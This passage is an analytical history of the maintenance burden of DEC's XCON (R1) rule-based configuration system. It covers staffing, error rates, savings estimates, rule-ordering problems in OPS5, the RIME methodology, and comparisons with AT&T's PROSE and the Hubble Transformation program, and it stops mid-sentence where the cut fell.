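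DEC's first five maintainers each spent three months learning the language, a total of 15 person-months. McDermott estimated that developing R1 to the point where DEC could start using it took less than one person-year. Training the maintainers therefore took more person-months than building the program, although they presumably did some useful work while they learned.

Polit remembered a longer and harder transition. Most of the group were engineers whom DEC had not chosen for their knowledge of AI, and they needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain the program themselves. This is compatible with the other account, in which three months was the time one person needed to learn the language. The year probably runs from R1's first regular use in January 1980 to DEC's takeover in January 1981, and includes planning and hiring. Polit also recalled that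 nobody in the group knew OPS4, the language of the version DEC first received. The OPS5 version had replaced it by the time most of the group arrived.

DEC then had the same trouble with XSEL, a program that helped sales staff choose parts for a customer and passed the order to XCON. XCON's maintainers had no time for a second system, so DEC had to train other employees to maintain it. This is one of the few direct signs of how busy the XCON staff were in the early 1980s.

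To avoid a third such episode, DEC set up a formal training program. Students took a 14-week introductory AI course taught by researchers from DEC and universities, then spent nine months as apprentices, building expert systems at a university or in one of DEC's AI groups. DEC wanted people who could support its systems and did not expect the program to produce researchers.

The course and the apprenticeship together took about a year, so a manager who expected many new products had to recruit well before they arrived. Turnover would also have been expensive. A maintainer who stayed for three years after training, for example, would have spent a quarter of their time on the payroll learning the job. Polit does not report how long people stayed.

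### DEC's other AI staff

As its interest in AI grew, DEC formed several groups that did not maintain XCON. The Knowledge Engineering Advanced Development Group, an offshoot of the XCON group, had four AI professionals. Other parts of DEC paid it to build expert systems, including one for chip design and one for diagnosing hardware faults. Polit belonged to the AI Technology Group, whose six members all had graduate degrees and worked mostly on engineering applications. That group was part of the AI Technology Center, which also had groups for manufacturing and customer service, a marketing group and the training program.

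A count of DEC's AI staff in the mid-1980s would therefore overstate the number who kept XCON's rules up to date. It would also leave out some people who helped, such as the plant staff who checked the configurations.

### How DEC found mistakes

For the formal trial of late 1979, DEC chose the 50 orders it had booked most recently, and the six experts examined R1's output in batches of ten. After each batch, they reported mistakes in the rules to McDermott and mistakes in the database to Mongirdas. The two men corrected these, and R1 then configured the affected orders again along with the next batch.

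The six experts spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the other 48, or about 58 hours in all. If all six worked on every order, that comes to about 348 person-hours, so they spent up to an average of 29 person-hours finding each of the 12 mistakes. All 12 were easy to fix, so even in a program less than a year old, finding a mistake could take far longer than correcting it.

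Carnegie Mellon had promised DEC a program that would configure at least 75 percent of orders correctly. R1 made 12 mistakes in 50 orders, so it configured at least 38 orders, or 76 percent, correctly. Only two of the mistakes involved the level of detail that DEC's human configurers normally handled. The other ten concerned finer details that they left to others. By the human configurers' standard, R1 configured at least 96 percent of the orders correctly.

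DEC could not keep six experts checking orders for an hour each, so in 1980 it relied on supervisors at its assembly plants, who filled out a form whenever they thought R1 had configured a system incorrectly. An engineer, Mongirdas, sorted these reports into five roughly equal classes, and some part of the group then dealt with each.

| Cause of the report | Approximate share of all orders | Who dealt with it |
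|---|---|---|
| Wrong description in the database | 8% | Data collection |
| Incorrect rule | 8% | Rules, with help from data collection |
| Missing configuration knowledge | 8% | Rules, with help from data collection |
| Error in the order data entered | 8% | Process development |
| Mistaken report | 8% | Process development |

McDermott thought the forms were extremely valuable because they served as a continuous test of the program. But the test depended on people who could recognize a bad configuration, and the first supervisor was the technical editor whose job R1 had taken over. If DEC had lost that skill once R1 was doing the work, it would also have lost its main way of noticing outdated rules.

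The mistaken reports also took up people's time without improving any rules. Somebody had to write the form, Mongirdas had to examine the configuration, and a member of the process group had to sort out the confusion. Two-fifths of the reports required no change to either the rules or the database.

### Why the results looked worse in the plants

After the 1979 test, people at DEC expected R1 to configure at least 90 percent of orders correctly soon. But between May and December 1980, the plants filed reports on about 40 percent of orders, and the program's performance disturbed many people.

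The 40 percent includes mistaken reports and data-entry errors, which had nothing to do with R1's knowledge. Without them, about 24 percent of orders revealed a fault in the rules or the database. The 12 mistakes in the 1979 test also included both kinds of fault and affected at most 24 percent of orders. R1 was therefore doing about as well in the plants as in the test. The match is partly luck, since McDermott says only that the five classes were fairly even, but the program had clearly not become much worse.

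R1 had not become much better, even though McDermott and Mongirdas had corrected every mistake the experts found. McDermott attributed this to R1 still being a very inexperienced configurer, since it had processed only a tiny fraction of the orders that customers could place. Correcting 12 mistakes did not fix the ones that the 50 orders had not revealed.

A standard statistical method, Good–Turing estimation, gives a rough idea of how many of those remained. It estimates the chance that the next case will show something new from the share of cases so far that showed something only once:

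chance of a new mistake ≈ mistakes seen exactly once ÷ orders checked = 12 ÷ 50 = 24%

The calculation assumes that all 12 mistakes were different and that later orders resembled the first 50. Some mistakes might have recurred if DEC had not corrected them between batches, so 24 percent is probably a little high. Even so, the test itself gave DEC little reason to expect 90 percent within months.

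R1 also had a harder job in 1980, when it had to handle more complex orders, new functions, a second model of computer and users at all of DEC's U.S. assembly plants. But a busy supervisor may have missed faults that six experts with an hour to spare would have caught. McDermott gives only one figure for the eight months, so it is impossible to tell how fast R1 improved, though he wrote of its "newfound reliability" by the beginning of 1981.

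The disappointment made McDermott worry whether DEC would accept a program that always made some mistakes. He thought many of R1's supporters still saw it as an ordinary program that its programmers could finish, but he preferred to compare it with a human expert: "When experts are finished, on the other hand, they're dead." On that view, DEC could not disband the team as it could after finishing an ordinary program, and would have to budget for maintainers for as long as it used XCON.

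### Later accuracy

Middlesex University's lecture page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 percent accuracy. If the standard was the same as in the 1980 problem reports, the share of orders affected by a fault in the program's knowledge had fallen from about 24 percent to between 2 and 5 percent. DEC achieved this while the range of computers XCON handled was growing and their parts were changing.

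But the page does not define accuracy, and R1's score in the 1979 test depended heavily on the definition. It was as low as 76 percent when the experts counted every detail and at least 96 percent when they counted only the details that human configurers worked out. If the later figure used the looser standard, XCON might not have improved at all.

XCON processed 80,000 orders between January 1980 and 1986, an average of about 11,000 to 13,000 a year. At 95 to 98 percent accuracy, it would have gotten about 220 to 650 orders wrong each year, enough to keep people busy.

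### The reported savings

The most common estimate is that XCON saved DEC $25 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* states this as fact, while Middlesex University reports it as an estimate made in 1986. Neither says who made the estimate, what it included or whether it was net of maintenance costs. The figures are identical, so they may well come from the same source.

A larger estimate has weaker support. *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year* (1986), an online article, puts the savings at $40 million for 1986, again without naming an estimator. The 1986 date must refer to the events rather than to publication, because the article describes that year in the past tense and credits a picture under a version of the Creative Commons licence released in 2013. It also says that McDermott wrote the original program in OPS5, although he began in OPS4. The $40 million could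 be a real DEC estimate for a later year or a larger set of programs, but the article is not good evidence that savings had reached that level by 1986.

At an average of 11,000 to 13,000 orders a year, the $25 million in savings comes to about $2,000 an order. XCON probably handled more orders than average in 1986, and if it handled 20,000, the figure would be $1,250. If an employee cost DEC $100,000 a year with overheads and worked 1,800 hours, an hour of work cost about $56, and $1,250 would have paid for 22 hours. The experts in 1979 needed about an hour to check a configuration. Unless a technical editor took most of a working week to configure one computer, the savings must have included more than editors' wages. Fewer missing parts and less delay in assembly are likely sources of the rest, but estimating those savings means guessing what would have gone wrong without the program.

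The estimate may also cover more than XCON. Time describes XCON as a system that helped salesmen choose parts, which was XSEL's job. If the $25 million included savings from XSEL, a fair comparison must also include the cost of the people who maintained XSEL.

DEC would have had to subtract three main costs from a gross saving. One was computer time, which was modest. In August 1980 an average order took 15 minutes on a VAX-11/780, so 13,000 orders would have kept one machine busy for 3,250 hours, or a little over a third of a year. Charles Forgy, the main designer of OPS, was working on a faster version of the language, and McDermott reported in 1981 that it would probably cut the time per order to about a minute and a half.

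Occasional rewriting was another cost. Middlesex University says that XCON needed "expensive rewriting" to restore its operation, but gives no date or price. That wording suggests the program had stopped working, whereas Soloway and colleagues found its performance satisfactory in 1987 and thought the problem was that it was getting harder to change. An estimate of one year's savings could easily omit the cost of a rewrite that took several years.

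The maintainers were probably the largest cost. At $100,000 each, the 12 people in the first group would have cost $1.2 million a year, about 5 percent of the estimated $25 million in savings. A group of 100 would have cost $10 million. So if the savings estimate is roughly right, XCON was worth maintaining whether or not the estimate was a net figure. For another company, with fewer orders or cheaper mistakes, the same staff might have cost more than they saved.

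### Hours per changed rule

A simple formula connects the size of a maintenance staff with the rate at which rules change:

staff = N × c × h / H

Here N is the number of rules, c is the yearly churn, h is the number of hours that maintainers spend on each changed rule in a year, and H is the number of hours that one person works in a year. N × c gives the number of rules changed, and multiplying by h gives the total hours of work. To find the hours per changed rule from a known staff, rearrange it:

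h = staff × H / (N × c)

The original group of 12 is the best figure for XCON's own staff. No comparable count for the mid-1980s has been found, nor has a maintenance budget. The calculation therefore has to start from 1981, when the group took over a program of about 850 rules, and use the 50 percent churn from the 1987 estimate, which gives about 425 changed rules a year. With H at 1,800 hours, the result depends on which people are counted as staff.

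| Staff counted | People | Hours per changed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 5 | 21 |
| Rules and data collection | 8 | 34 |
| The whole group | 12 | 51 |

These figures are almost certainly too high for the changes alone, because they assume that the five people did nothing else. They also wrote new rules, which churn does not include. If XCON grew by 60 rules a month in 1981, as it did on average over the following years, they wrote about 720 new rules and changed 425 old ones. That is about eight hours of work for each new or changed rule.

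The development work of 1979 and 1980 provides a check on how long it took to write a rule. McDermott wrote the 250 rules of the first version in about three person-months, which is less than two hours per rule at 150 hours a month. The 50 rules for configuring incomplete orders a second time took less than a person-month, or under three hours each. Two programmers wrote the 100 rules for floor layout in about three months. That is about four and a half hours per rule if three months was their combined time, or about nine if each worked three months.

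An experienced programmer could write a rule in two to nine hours, including the time to design the function it belonged to. DEC's maintainers were less experienced, and they also had to work out from a report which rule was at fault and check that the correction caused no problems elsewhere. Eight hours per rule is a plausible average for them, and 21 is possible if many changes were difficult.

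The range matters much more for the larger rule base of 1987. Soloway and colleagues' figures imply 3,100 changed rules a year, and the staff needed to change them would have been:

| Hours per changed rule | Where the figure comes from | Staff needed in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | McDermott's speed in writing the first version | 3 |
| 8 | Five maintainers in 1981, counting new rules | 14 |
| 21 | Five maintainers in 1981, ignoring new rules | 36 |
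| 51 | The whole group in 1981, ignoring new rules | 88 |

If XCON was also still gaining about 720 rules a year, DEC would have needed about three more people to write them at eight hours each. If a reliable staff figure for 1987 turns up, it can be converted into time spent per changed rule. Each person who worked full time on changing old rules would have provided 1,800 hours for 3,100 rules, or about 35 minutes per rule. A staff of 20 would have provided just under 12 hours per rule.

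An average like this hides large differences between changes. Replacing a part's name in a condition might take a few minutes, while a new kind of connection between parts could require weeks of discussion with engineers before anyone edited a rule. DEC could have lowered the average by making many trivial edits, without speeding up the difficult ones.

The formula also counts only the people DEC assigned to the job, not the plant supervisors who found mistakes, the engineers who explained new products or, in 1980, the programmers at Carnegie Mellon. If the count includes trainees, their hours make each change look more expensive than it would be for a trained maintainer.

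A staff figure also doesn't show how much work DEC left undone. Suppose 3,100 rules needed changing in a year at eight hours each, but DEC had only ten people, who worked 18,000 hours between them. They would have changed 2,250 rules and left 850 stale. Dividing their hours by all 3,100 rules would give a little under six hours per rule and understate the work needed to maintain XCON.

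## Why one change could break other rules, and what RIME did about it

The time it took to change one of XCON's rules depended partly on how many other rules the maintainer had to read first. Advocates of rule languages expected that number to be small, because each rule states when it applies, so in principle a programmer can add one without touching the others. McDermott thought the ease of adding unplanned functions to R1 in 1980 supported this view. The 500 rules he added in mid-1979 had not required major changes to the old ones either.

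This evidence is about adding rules. The new rules mostly covered situations that the old ones did not, and McDermott, who worked on the second pass for incomplete orders, had just helped to rewrite the whole program. By 1987, however, most of the work was on existing rules. To change one safely, a maintainer has to know what it does for the rest of the program.

In 1981, McDermott mentioned the difficulty only in parentheses. A rule fired when its conditions were met, unless a more specific rule fired first and changed the situation so that the general rule no longer applied.

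### How the rules controlled the order of work

Most of XCON's configuration rules combined a fact about DEC's products with instructions about when to use it, which researchers call control knowledge. In *Configuration Expert Systems*, Neumann (1988) argues that if-then rules encourage programmers to mix the two, because rules define a process without defining its order. They suit jobs in which the overall order matters little. The order does matter when configuring a computer, so XCON's programmers had to use the rules themselves to set it. Neumann, of the University of Hamburg, was helping to develop a configuration tool that relied much less on rules and so had a reason to emphasize their faults, but the mixture is easy to see in individual rules.

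One of R1's rules, which McDermott published in translation, dealt with a multiplexer terminal interface, a board for connecting terminals. The rule had eight conditions, one of which was that the board had no panel space yet. Its only action was to start another subtask, which checked the panel space, so the rule served only to make one step happen before another.

*OPS-5 Rules*, a page of UT Austin course notes, gives a made-up rule in XCON's style that both installs a power supply and sets the program's next task. It has three conditions: the current goal is to assign a power supply to a cabinet, the figure for amps is above 5, and the figure for free space is above 7. Its four actions install the power supply, subtract 7 from the free space, delete the current goal and set a new one concerning the power cord. The goal condition and the last two actions control the order of work. To make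 such a program check the fans before the power cord, a programmer would have to edit this rule, even though nothing about power supplies had changed.

R1's rules also relied on unstated assumptions. McDermott grouped the rules by subtask partly so that each one could "presuppose certain things about the current state" of the configuration and need fewer conditions. This kept the rules short, but a maintainer who changed the order of two subtasks could make a presupposition false without editing, or even seeing, the rule that depended on it.

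R1 could also enter the same subtask several times. In a trace that Neumann reprints, it entered the subtask of assigning a power supply six times in about 200 cycles, including once after adding adaptors and once after filling the memory slots. A maintainer who changed a rule in that subtask to fix a problem that arose one of those times could also change what happened the other five.

The interpreter also affected the order by giving priority to more specific rules. According to UT Austin's *Conflict Resolution*, OPS5 gave priority to rules that matched the most recently added data as well, and an instantiation could fire only once. Two rules could therefore run in the right order although neither mentioned the other, and a maintainer who read both would find no sign that the order mattered.

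### A constructed example

The following example is hypothetical and uses none of DEC's rules. Three rules mount disk drives in a cabinet.

| Rule | Conditions | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Place | The subtask is mounting drives; a drive has no place; an open cabinet has a free space | Put the drive in the space |
| 2. Connect | The subtask is mounting drives; a drive has a place but no cable; its cabinet is open | Connect a cable to the drive |
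| 3. Finish | The subtask is mounting drives | End the subtask |

Suppose an order has one drive and a cabinet with one space. Rule 1 places the drive, rule 2 connects it, and rule 3 ends the subtask. Rule 3 matches from the start, but it fires last because it is the most general of the three.

Now the manufacturer introduces an optional door for the cabinet, and a maintainer adds a fourth rule.

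| Rule | Conditions | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Close | The subtask is mounting drives; a drive has a place; its cabinet is open and full; the order includes a door for that cabinet | Fit the door and mark the cabinet as closed |

On an order with a door, rule 1 places the drive as before, and then rules 2 and 4 both match. Rule 4 matches the same subtask, drive and cabinet as rule 2, plus the door, so the interpreter treats it as the special case and selects it. The preference for recent data makes no difference, because both rules match the drive and cabinet that rule 1 has just changed. Rule 4 closes the cabinet. Rule 2 requires an open cabinet, so it no longer matches, and rule 3 ends the subtask. The rules have fired in the order 1, 4, 3, and the drive has no cable.

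Rule 4 is correct on its own, since a full cabinet with a door on order does need its door fitted. An engineer who checked only that rule would probably approve it. Orders without a door still come out correctly, so rerunning old orders would not reveal the mistake.

A program built like R1 would not detect the missing cable either, because R1 did not test whether a subtask had reached its goal. McDermott reasoned that when none of a subtask's rules matched, "all that can be done has been done". In the example, no further rule matches even though the work is incomplete.

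The obvious repair is to make rule 4 require that the drive has a cable, which works with one drive. With two drives in the cabinet, rule 4 can match the first drive, which has a cable, while the second still lacks one. OPS5 would still connect the second drive before fitting the door, because rule 1 changed that drive's record more recently. The result would be correct, but none of the four rules specifies that order. If somebody later added a rule that updated the first drive's record at that point, the door could again go on too early.

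A more reliable repair is to let rule 4 fire only if every drive in the cabinet has a cable. DEC's programmers used such conditions. For example, the University of Auckland reproduces a rule for mounting an RL02 disk drive that cannot fire while any drive on the IDC bus has not yet been placed, or while the unibus cabinets have disk space left. Such conditions make the order in which rules fire more definite, but they also tie one product's rules to another's. If DEC had introduced a new drive for the IDC bus and nobody had written a rule to place it, the RL02 rule could not have fired on any customer order that contained both drives. Unless another rule handled the RL02, it would also have remained unmounted, and a maintainer who investigated the RL02 would have found that its own rule was correct.

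### Why the problem grew with the rule base

In 1980 each of R1's 84 configuration subtasks had about eight rules, so anyone adding a rule to a subtask had about eight others to compare it with. If DEC had spread the 6,200 rules of 1987 over the same 84 subtasks, each would have had about 74. Eight rules form 28 pairs in which one rule might interfere with the other, and 74 rules form 2,701. DEC must have added subtasks as XCON took on more work, which would have kept each subtask smaller, but no later count of subtasks has been found.

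According to Neumann's summary, Soloway and colleagues examined the code and found that XCON's developers had increasing trouble getting rules to fire in the right order. Over the years, programmers had used various tricks to force the order they wanted, so understanding one part of the program did not necessarily help with another. Some rules also served more than one situation, and a maintainer changing one of them could not easily be sure what its author had originally meant it to do.

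The general rules that McDermott's group had favoured in the 1980 rewrite were open to the same problem. Before splitting one to suit a new product, a maintainer had to work out which other situations depended on it.

A cautious maintainer who is unsure what a rule is for will often leave it alone and write an exception. This solves the immediate problem but gives the next person another rule to consider, and the exception works only if the interpreter chooses it over the original. The difficulty of changing old rules may therefore have contributed to XCON's growth, though it is impossible to tell from DEC's published counts by how much.

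Yen and colleagues, who did not work at DEC, called XCON's maintenance a "nightmare". They traced much of the trouble in large rule bases to rules whose function nobody had clearly specified, but they took that diagnosis from Soloway and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation. Their own remedy was CLASP, a system in which a rule's only action is to call a named operation, such as displaying a car's status. Separate pieces of code, called methods, carry out the operation in different situations, and each operation has its own stated policy for choosing among them. One operation might use the most specific method, while another might use all that apply, so that a driver sees the warnings for both low tire pressure and low brake fluid. OPS5 had one selection policy for the entire program, which users had to adapt to every purpose.

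### What RIME changed

DEC and Carnegie Mellon researchers had been working on R1's structure for several years before the conversion. *The Taming of R1* (van de Brug, Bachant and McDermott, 1986) already covered knowledge representation and problem-solving. Two years later, Bachant described RIME as a programming methodology that helps people design and develop an expert system. DEC used it to write R1's successor, XCON-in-RIME.

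RIME let programmers assign rules with a common purpose to a problem space, which corresponded to a subtask. Neumann explains that they could then choose a problem-solving method for that space, and RIME supplied rules that enforced its sequence of steps. Many subtasks could use a method with four steps, which in simplified form are:

1. *Propose.* Suggest operators, that is, possible actions, for the current goal.
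2. *Eliminate.* Judge how suitable they are and discard some.
3. *Apply.* Carry out what remains.
4. *Evaluate.* Review the goal, then repeat the steps or leave the problem space.

RIME also had templates for the permitted kinds of rule. Programmers could write only these kinds, which prevented many of the improvised tricks used in the old code.

The cabinet example shows the difference this could make. The table is again an invented illustration, and it follows the four steps but doesn't use RIME's actual notation.

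| Step | What the rules would do |
|---|---|
| Propose | Suggest placing a drive that has no place, connecting a placed drive that has no cable, or fitting a door to a full cabinet |
| Eliminate | Discard the suggestion to fit the door if any drive in the cabinet lacks a cable |
| Apply | Carry out the remaining suggestion |
| Evaluate | Leave the problem space if every drive has a place and a cable and any door is on; otherwise start again |

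In RIME, the maintainer who adds the door writes a rule that can only suggest fitting it. The restriction on when to fit it belongs among the rules that eliminate suggestions, where the next maintainer knows to look. Somebody still has to know that the cable must go on first and write that restriction. If nobody does, the program may still close the cabinet too early, but the last step then reveals a drive without a cable, whereas the OPS5 version ended the subtask without any check.

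Dividing the rule base into problem spaces could also have let maintainers specialize. Someone who knew disk drives well could have learned the spaces for mounting and connecting them without studying memory boards. Specializing would have been harder the more often one space relied on results from another, as the RL02 rule relied on the placement of other drives.

The new form also takes more rules. Written in full, the four OPS5 rules in the example become about eight: three that propose, one that eliminates, three that apply and one that evaluates. Each is shorter and easier to read, but a new product may require changes to more of them. The time per changed rule could therefore fall while the time per new product stayed the same. The extra rules could also explain part of the increase from 6,200 rules to 10,129, if the later total included RIME rules.

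### Rules with assigned roles

Bachant's longer-term aim was for RIME to lay the groundwork for a tool that could automatically collect the knowledge XCON needed. People at DEC understood XCON's task well enough to use the program every day, but not well enough to design such a tool.

Other researchers had already built tools of this kind for narrower tasks. One of them, SALT, helped to create a program for designing elevators. Yost (1992) explains in *TAQL* that programs built with SALT design something piece by piece and revise earlier choices whenever those choices violate a constraint. An engineer therefore has to supply only three kinds of knowledge: how to propose the next part of the design, how to recognize a violation and how to fix it. For example, one constraint in the elevator program requires at least 6.5 inches of door space for two-speed doors. The engineer enters this constraint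 in a form, and SALT turns it into OPS5 code.

Someone adding a constraint in SALT does not have to decide when the program should check it. Birmingham and Klinker (1993), in *Knowledge-acquisition tools with explicit problem-solving models*, say that the role alone determines when a piece of knowledge is used. Klinker worked at DEC. Roles also let a tool look for gaps. SALT prompts the user for a fix for every constraint and warns them if two formulas depend on each other's results. A programmer using OPS5 had to find such problems by reading the rules or noticing a bad configuration.

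By 1992, nobody had succeeded in building a tool like SALT for XCON's own task, "despite serious efforts", as Yost put it. Yost was not an outsider, since DEC had given the research some support and John McDermott was one of Yost's advisers. Each tool like SALT depended on a single, tightly defined method, and many tasks did not quite fit one. When a task went slightly beyond what the tool could express, a programmer had to write the missing part by hand. The tool's automatic checks did not cover that code because it had no place among the tool's roles.

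New products can also make the roles themselves out of date. Birmingham and Klinker imagine a tool for designing computers that treats processors and memory as physically separate subsystems. If a manufacturer then puts both on one chip, an engineer can't just enter it as another part, because it contradicts the tool's basic assumption. A programmer has to revise the tool's model. A structured rule base makes the changes its designers expected easier, but it can make an unexpected change larger. RIME's use of four general steps rather than SALT's narrower method was probably a sensible compromise, given how varied DEC's products were.

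### The 1987 assessment

Soloway and colleagues compared the existing XCON with XCON-in-RIME to judge whether the new version would be easier to maintain. DEC had not finished XCON-in-RIME, so nobody could yet compare a year's maintenance of the two programs, and they therefore wrote of RIME's "potential".

Neumann emphasizes intelligibility, meaning whether a developer could tell what a rule was for and when it would fire. By that standard the argument for RIME is persuasive, because it had a feature aimed at each of the old code's problems, which were uncertain order, improvised control and rules with several purposes. But Neumann reports no saving in hours and calls RIME only a "partial remedy". Code that is easier to read should make it faster to find the right rule and predict the effect of a change. It would do less to shorten the discussions with engineers about how a new product worked,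 or the testing afterwards.

DEC was also assessing its own solution. Bachant, who co-wrote the assessment, had helped develop RIME and so had an interest in a favourable result.

RIME's effect is also hard to isolate because XCON-in-RIME was both a new design and a fresh start. Any careful rewrite, even one in OPS5, would probably have cleared away old tricks and duplicated rules, as happened in 1980. To measure that effect, DEC would have needed to compare XCON-in-RIME with a newly cleaned-up OPS5 version. Maintainers of similar experience could then have made the same past product changes in both, while somebody recorded the hours each change took and the errors it caused in other rules.

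### After the conversion

Converting a program that changed so quickly was a maintenance problem. At 50 percent annual churn, a rule DEC converted in January had about an even chance of needing a change before the following January. While both versions existed, maintainers would have had to make many product changes twice or let the new version fall behind.

There is little published evidence on how XCON fared afterwards. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* is a retrospective by members of DEC's team, written after about ten years of work on configuration systems. The RL02 rule comes from that article. If it was written in RIME, the new version still used conditions to control the order of work. The rule's first condition names the current step, much as a problem space would, but other conditions delay the rule until other drives have their places.

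The RL02 rule also selects a drive, a controller and a cabinet, and then carries out the placement, so it does not seem to have a single role in the four-step method. DEC may not have fully converted this part of XCON, or RIME's rules may have been less strictly divided in practice than in Neumann's simplified description. The comments printed beside the conditions explain why several of them are there, which would have helped a maintainer.

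XCON's size remained a concern. The University of Auckland reports that XCON's growth led to further research on managing large expert systems. No figures have been found for the hours each change took before and after the conversion, so RIME's savings can't be measured directly.

The staffing formula gives a rough idea of what RIME might have saved. At eight hours for each of 3,100 changed rules, DEC would have needed about 14 people. If RIME had cut the time to six hours per rule, DEC would have needed about ten. But if RIME had also split the old rules so that the same product changes affected 50 percent more of them, DEC would have needed between 15 and 16. It is therefore more useful to compare the total time needed to accommodate a new product than the time needed to change each rule.

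RIME could have prevented some edits altogether, because separating the order of steps from the facts about products lets a programmer insert a step without editing all the rules around it. The rest of the churn came from DEC's engineers, who would have gone on introducing drives, cabinets and processors at the same rate whatever language the maintainers used. For those changes, RIME could only reduce the work each new product required.

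## What other maintained systems show about the same burden

XCON may have taken so much work to maintain because of its rule language, because DEC changed its products so quickly, or because the program's success led DEC to keep extending it to more computers. XCON's record alone isn't enough to separate these causes. Comparisons with knowledge-based systems at other organizations can help narrow them down, since those systems shared only some of these features. The comparisons can't settle the question, because the systems also differed from XCON in size, staff and purpose.

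### PROSE and its product descriptions

AT&T sold telephone equipment that, like DEC's computers, came with many options. The first product that PROSE configured was the DACS IV-2000, which routed digital signals between telephone lines. A full installation had nine frames, called bays, each with up to four shelves of electronics. There were 13 types of bay, and Wright and colleagues thought there might be more than 100,000 possible configurations. Before PROSE, getting the specifications for an order to the factory generally took 7 to 14 days.

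AT&T had trouble keeping product knowledge current even without an expert system. Its official information was in engineering drawings that many employees could not read, so people copied the ordering information into paper guides, spreadsheets and small configuration programs. These copies often went out of date, and PROSE's developers wanted a single source that everyone could use.

The product knowledge in the DACS IV-2000 configurator was written in C-Classic, a language for describing objects by their properties and the limits on those properties. These descriptions define a valid shelf or bay, and conventional programs control how the descriptions are used. The product knowledge made up only 15 percent of the code.

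One kind of shelf shows how this worked. It has seven slots, which hold two kinds of circuit pack (a plug-in board). DS1 packs handle the telephone lines, and monitoring packs check the signals. AT&T's product experts called a constraint like this a compatibility rule:

DS1 packs ≤ 7 − monitoring packs

With two monitoring packs, the shelf has room for at most five DS1 packs. Another rule calculates how many the customer needs:

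DS1 packs = (DS1 lines ÷ 28) − common packs

A common pack is a bundle of power and interface boards, and the shelf can have at most one. Suppose a customer wants 168 lines, one common pack and two monitoring packs. The shelf needs 168 ÷ 28 − 1 = 5 DS1 packs, which is the limit. For 196 lines it would need six, so PROSE would report an error and let the user decide which requirement to give up.

Each PROSE rule applies as soon as the numbers it needs are available, and it only adds a restriction. Six packs are too many for five slots, whichever number PROSE calculates first. In an OPS5 program, by contrast, the order could matter, because a rule could close a cabinet before another rule had connected the drive inside it.

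PROSE could use the same descriptions to generate a configuration or verify one. To prepare a price quote, it searched for valid configurations with one bay, then two, and so on, because the number of bays largely determined the cost. A clerk could also type in a parts list that a customer had drawn up independently, and PROSE would check it. A maintainer's correction to a rule therefore reached the sales, engineering and customer service programs at the same time.

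C-Classic also checked the descriptions for contradictions when it loaded them, which Wright and colleagues found very helpful for catching mistakes. But a description can be out of date without contradicting anything. If AT&T had added an eighth slot to the shelf, a maintainer would have had to change the seven in the compatibility rule and also the published description's limit of zero to seven packs of each kind. Overlooking those limits would not have created a contradiction, since seven packs satisfy both a limit of seven and a limit of eight, but PROSE would have kept rejecting shelves with eight DS1 packs. However, all three numbers were in the code for one shelf, where a maintainer was likely to see them together.

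Soon after the first release, AT&T made sweeping changes to the DACS IV-2000. The developers handled them by editing only the product knowledge. Some customers then asked to see only certain classes of configuration, which required small changes to the search program instead.

Seven engineers and developers designed and built PROSE, and the first release took eight months in 1990. Wright and colleagues do not report the number of compatibility rules, the size of the maintenance staff or the hours spent on changes. They say later configurators took a fraction of the time of the first, but part of that saving came from reusing the conventional code. They were also describing their own system, so PROSE is better evidence that this design could work than of how much effort it saved.

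### Whether the domain sets the churn

Some of AT&T's products changed at a rate approaching the 40 to 50 percent a year that DEC had estimated for XCON, even though AT&T described its products in a very different way. This suggests that XCON's churn came mostly from selling equipment with many options in a competitive market, rather than from its rule language.

However, the comparison is loose because the AT&T figure describes products, and nobody reported what share of PROSE's descriptions the maintainers edited in a year. DEC and AT&T were also in similar businesses, so a stronger test would include a company whose products rarely changed, to see whether its rules stayed the same too.

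Later experience with the same family of languages gives a rare clue about where changes were made. *Usability Issues in Knowledge Representation Systems* (McGuinness and Patel-Schneider, 1998) describes how developers looked at what people typically added to configuration programs. Generally, only certain classes of product gained new subclasses, and new individual items followed regular patterns, so the developers could build an editing tool for just those additions. This evidence covers additions rather than edits, but it suggests that at least some of the work was concentrated in predictable places.

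By 1998, PROSE had grown into a family of programs that had configured more than $4 billion worth of equipment, according to *Conceptual modelling for configuration* (McGuinness and Wright, 1998). Ford had more difficulty with a similar approach. In 1990 it began planning assembly work with a system that held its knowledge in KL-ONE, the language from which C-Classic descended. *Knowledge base maintenance using cultural algorithms* (Rychtyckyj and Reynolds, 2002) reports that this knowledge had become very difficult to maintain as Ford's business and manufacturing processes changed. Ford kept the system for more than 25 years, but *Ontology Re-Engineering* describes how the company had to rework the knowledge to keep it viable. Wright and colleagues wrote about PROSE after only three years of use, when such problems had had less time to build up.

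### The Hubble proposal system

The Space Telescope Science Institute in Baltimore used XCON's rule language to write Transformation, a program that turned astronomers' proposals for the Hubble Space Telescope into detailed observing plans. It put the observations in order, grouped them to save time and added any extra steps the telescope needed. The institute began using it in December 1985, when the telescope was still on the ground. Eight months later, the main designer handed the rules over to a colleague with little previous involvement in the project.

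The handover raised the question of which other rules a new rule might affect, a problem DEC's maintainers would have recognized. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) note in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* that the rules were grouped into files by purpose. A maintainer adding a rule for grouping exposures (single observations) could find plenty of examples to copy, but the file did not show how the new rule would affect later stages.

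They proposed drawing a network of the rules. A link would run from one rule to another if something the first rule's actions created or changed could match a condition of the second. For a program with n rules, they measured coupling as

coupling = number of links ÷ n²

A value of 1 would mean that any rule could interfere with any other. The network also shows indirect conflicts. For example, one rule in the Hubble program recorded that two exposures might belong together, and several other rules used that record. A new rule that deleted the record could stop all of those rules from firing, even though it created nothing for them to match.

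The network is more useful to a maintainer than the ratio. If every rule has links to ten others, coupling is 10 percent in a program of 100 rules and 1 percent in a program of 1,000, but a maintainer still has ten rules to check after each change. The average number of links per rule would be a better guide to the maintenance work. Lindenmayer and colleagues had not yet built the tool and gave no coupling value for their own program.

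The program soon became much harder to maintain. Gerb, who worked on it at the institute, reports that it reached almost 1,000 rules and more than 100,000 lines of code. To predict which rule would fire next, a programmer had to understand the whole rule base, and Gerb calls this "a hopeless undertaking" at that size. Some improvements took ten times longer than the developers expected.

Many of the extra rules came from a limitation of OPS5. A condition could list alternative values for one property, but a rule could not require that either one item or another be present in working memory. A programmer who wanted "A, and either B or D, and C" had to write one rule for A, B and C and another for A, D and C. The numbers multiply when there are several such choices. Gerb gives the example of five choices with four options each, which would take

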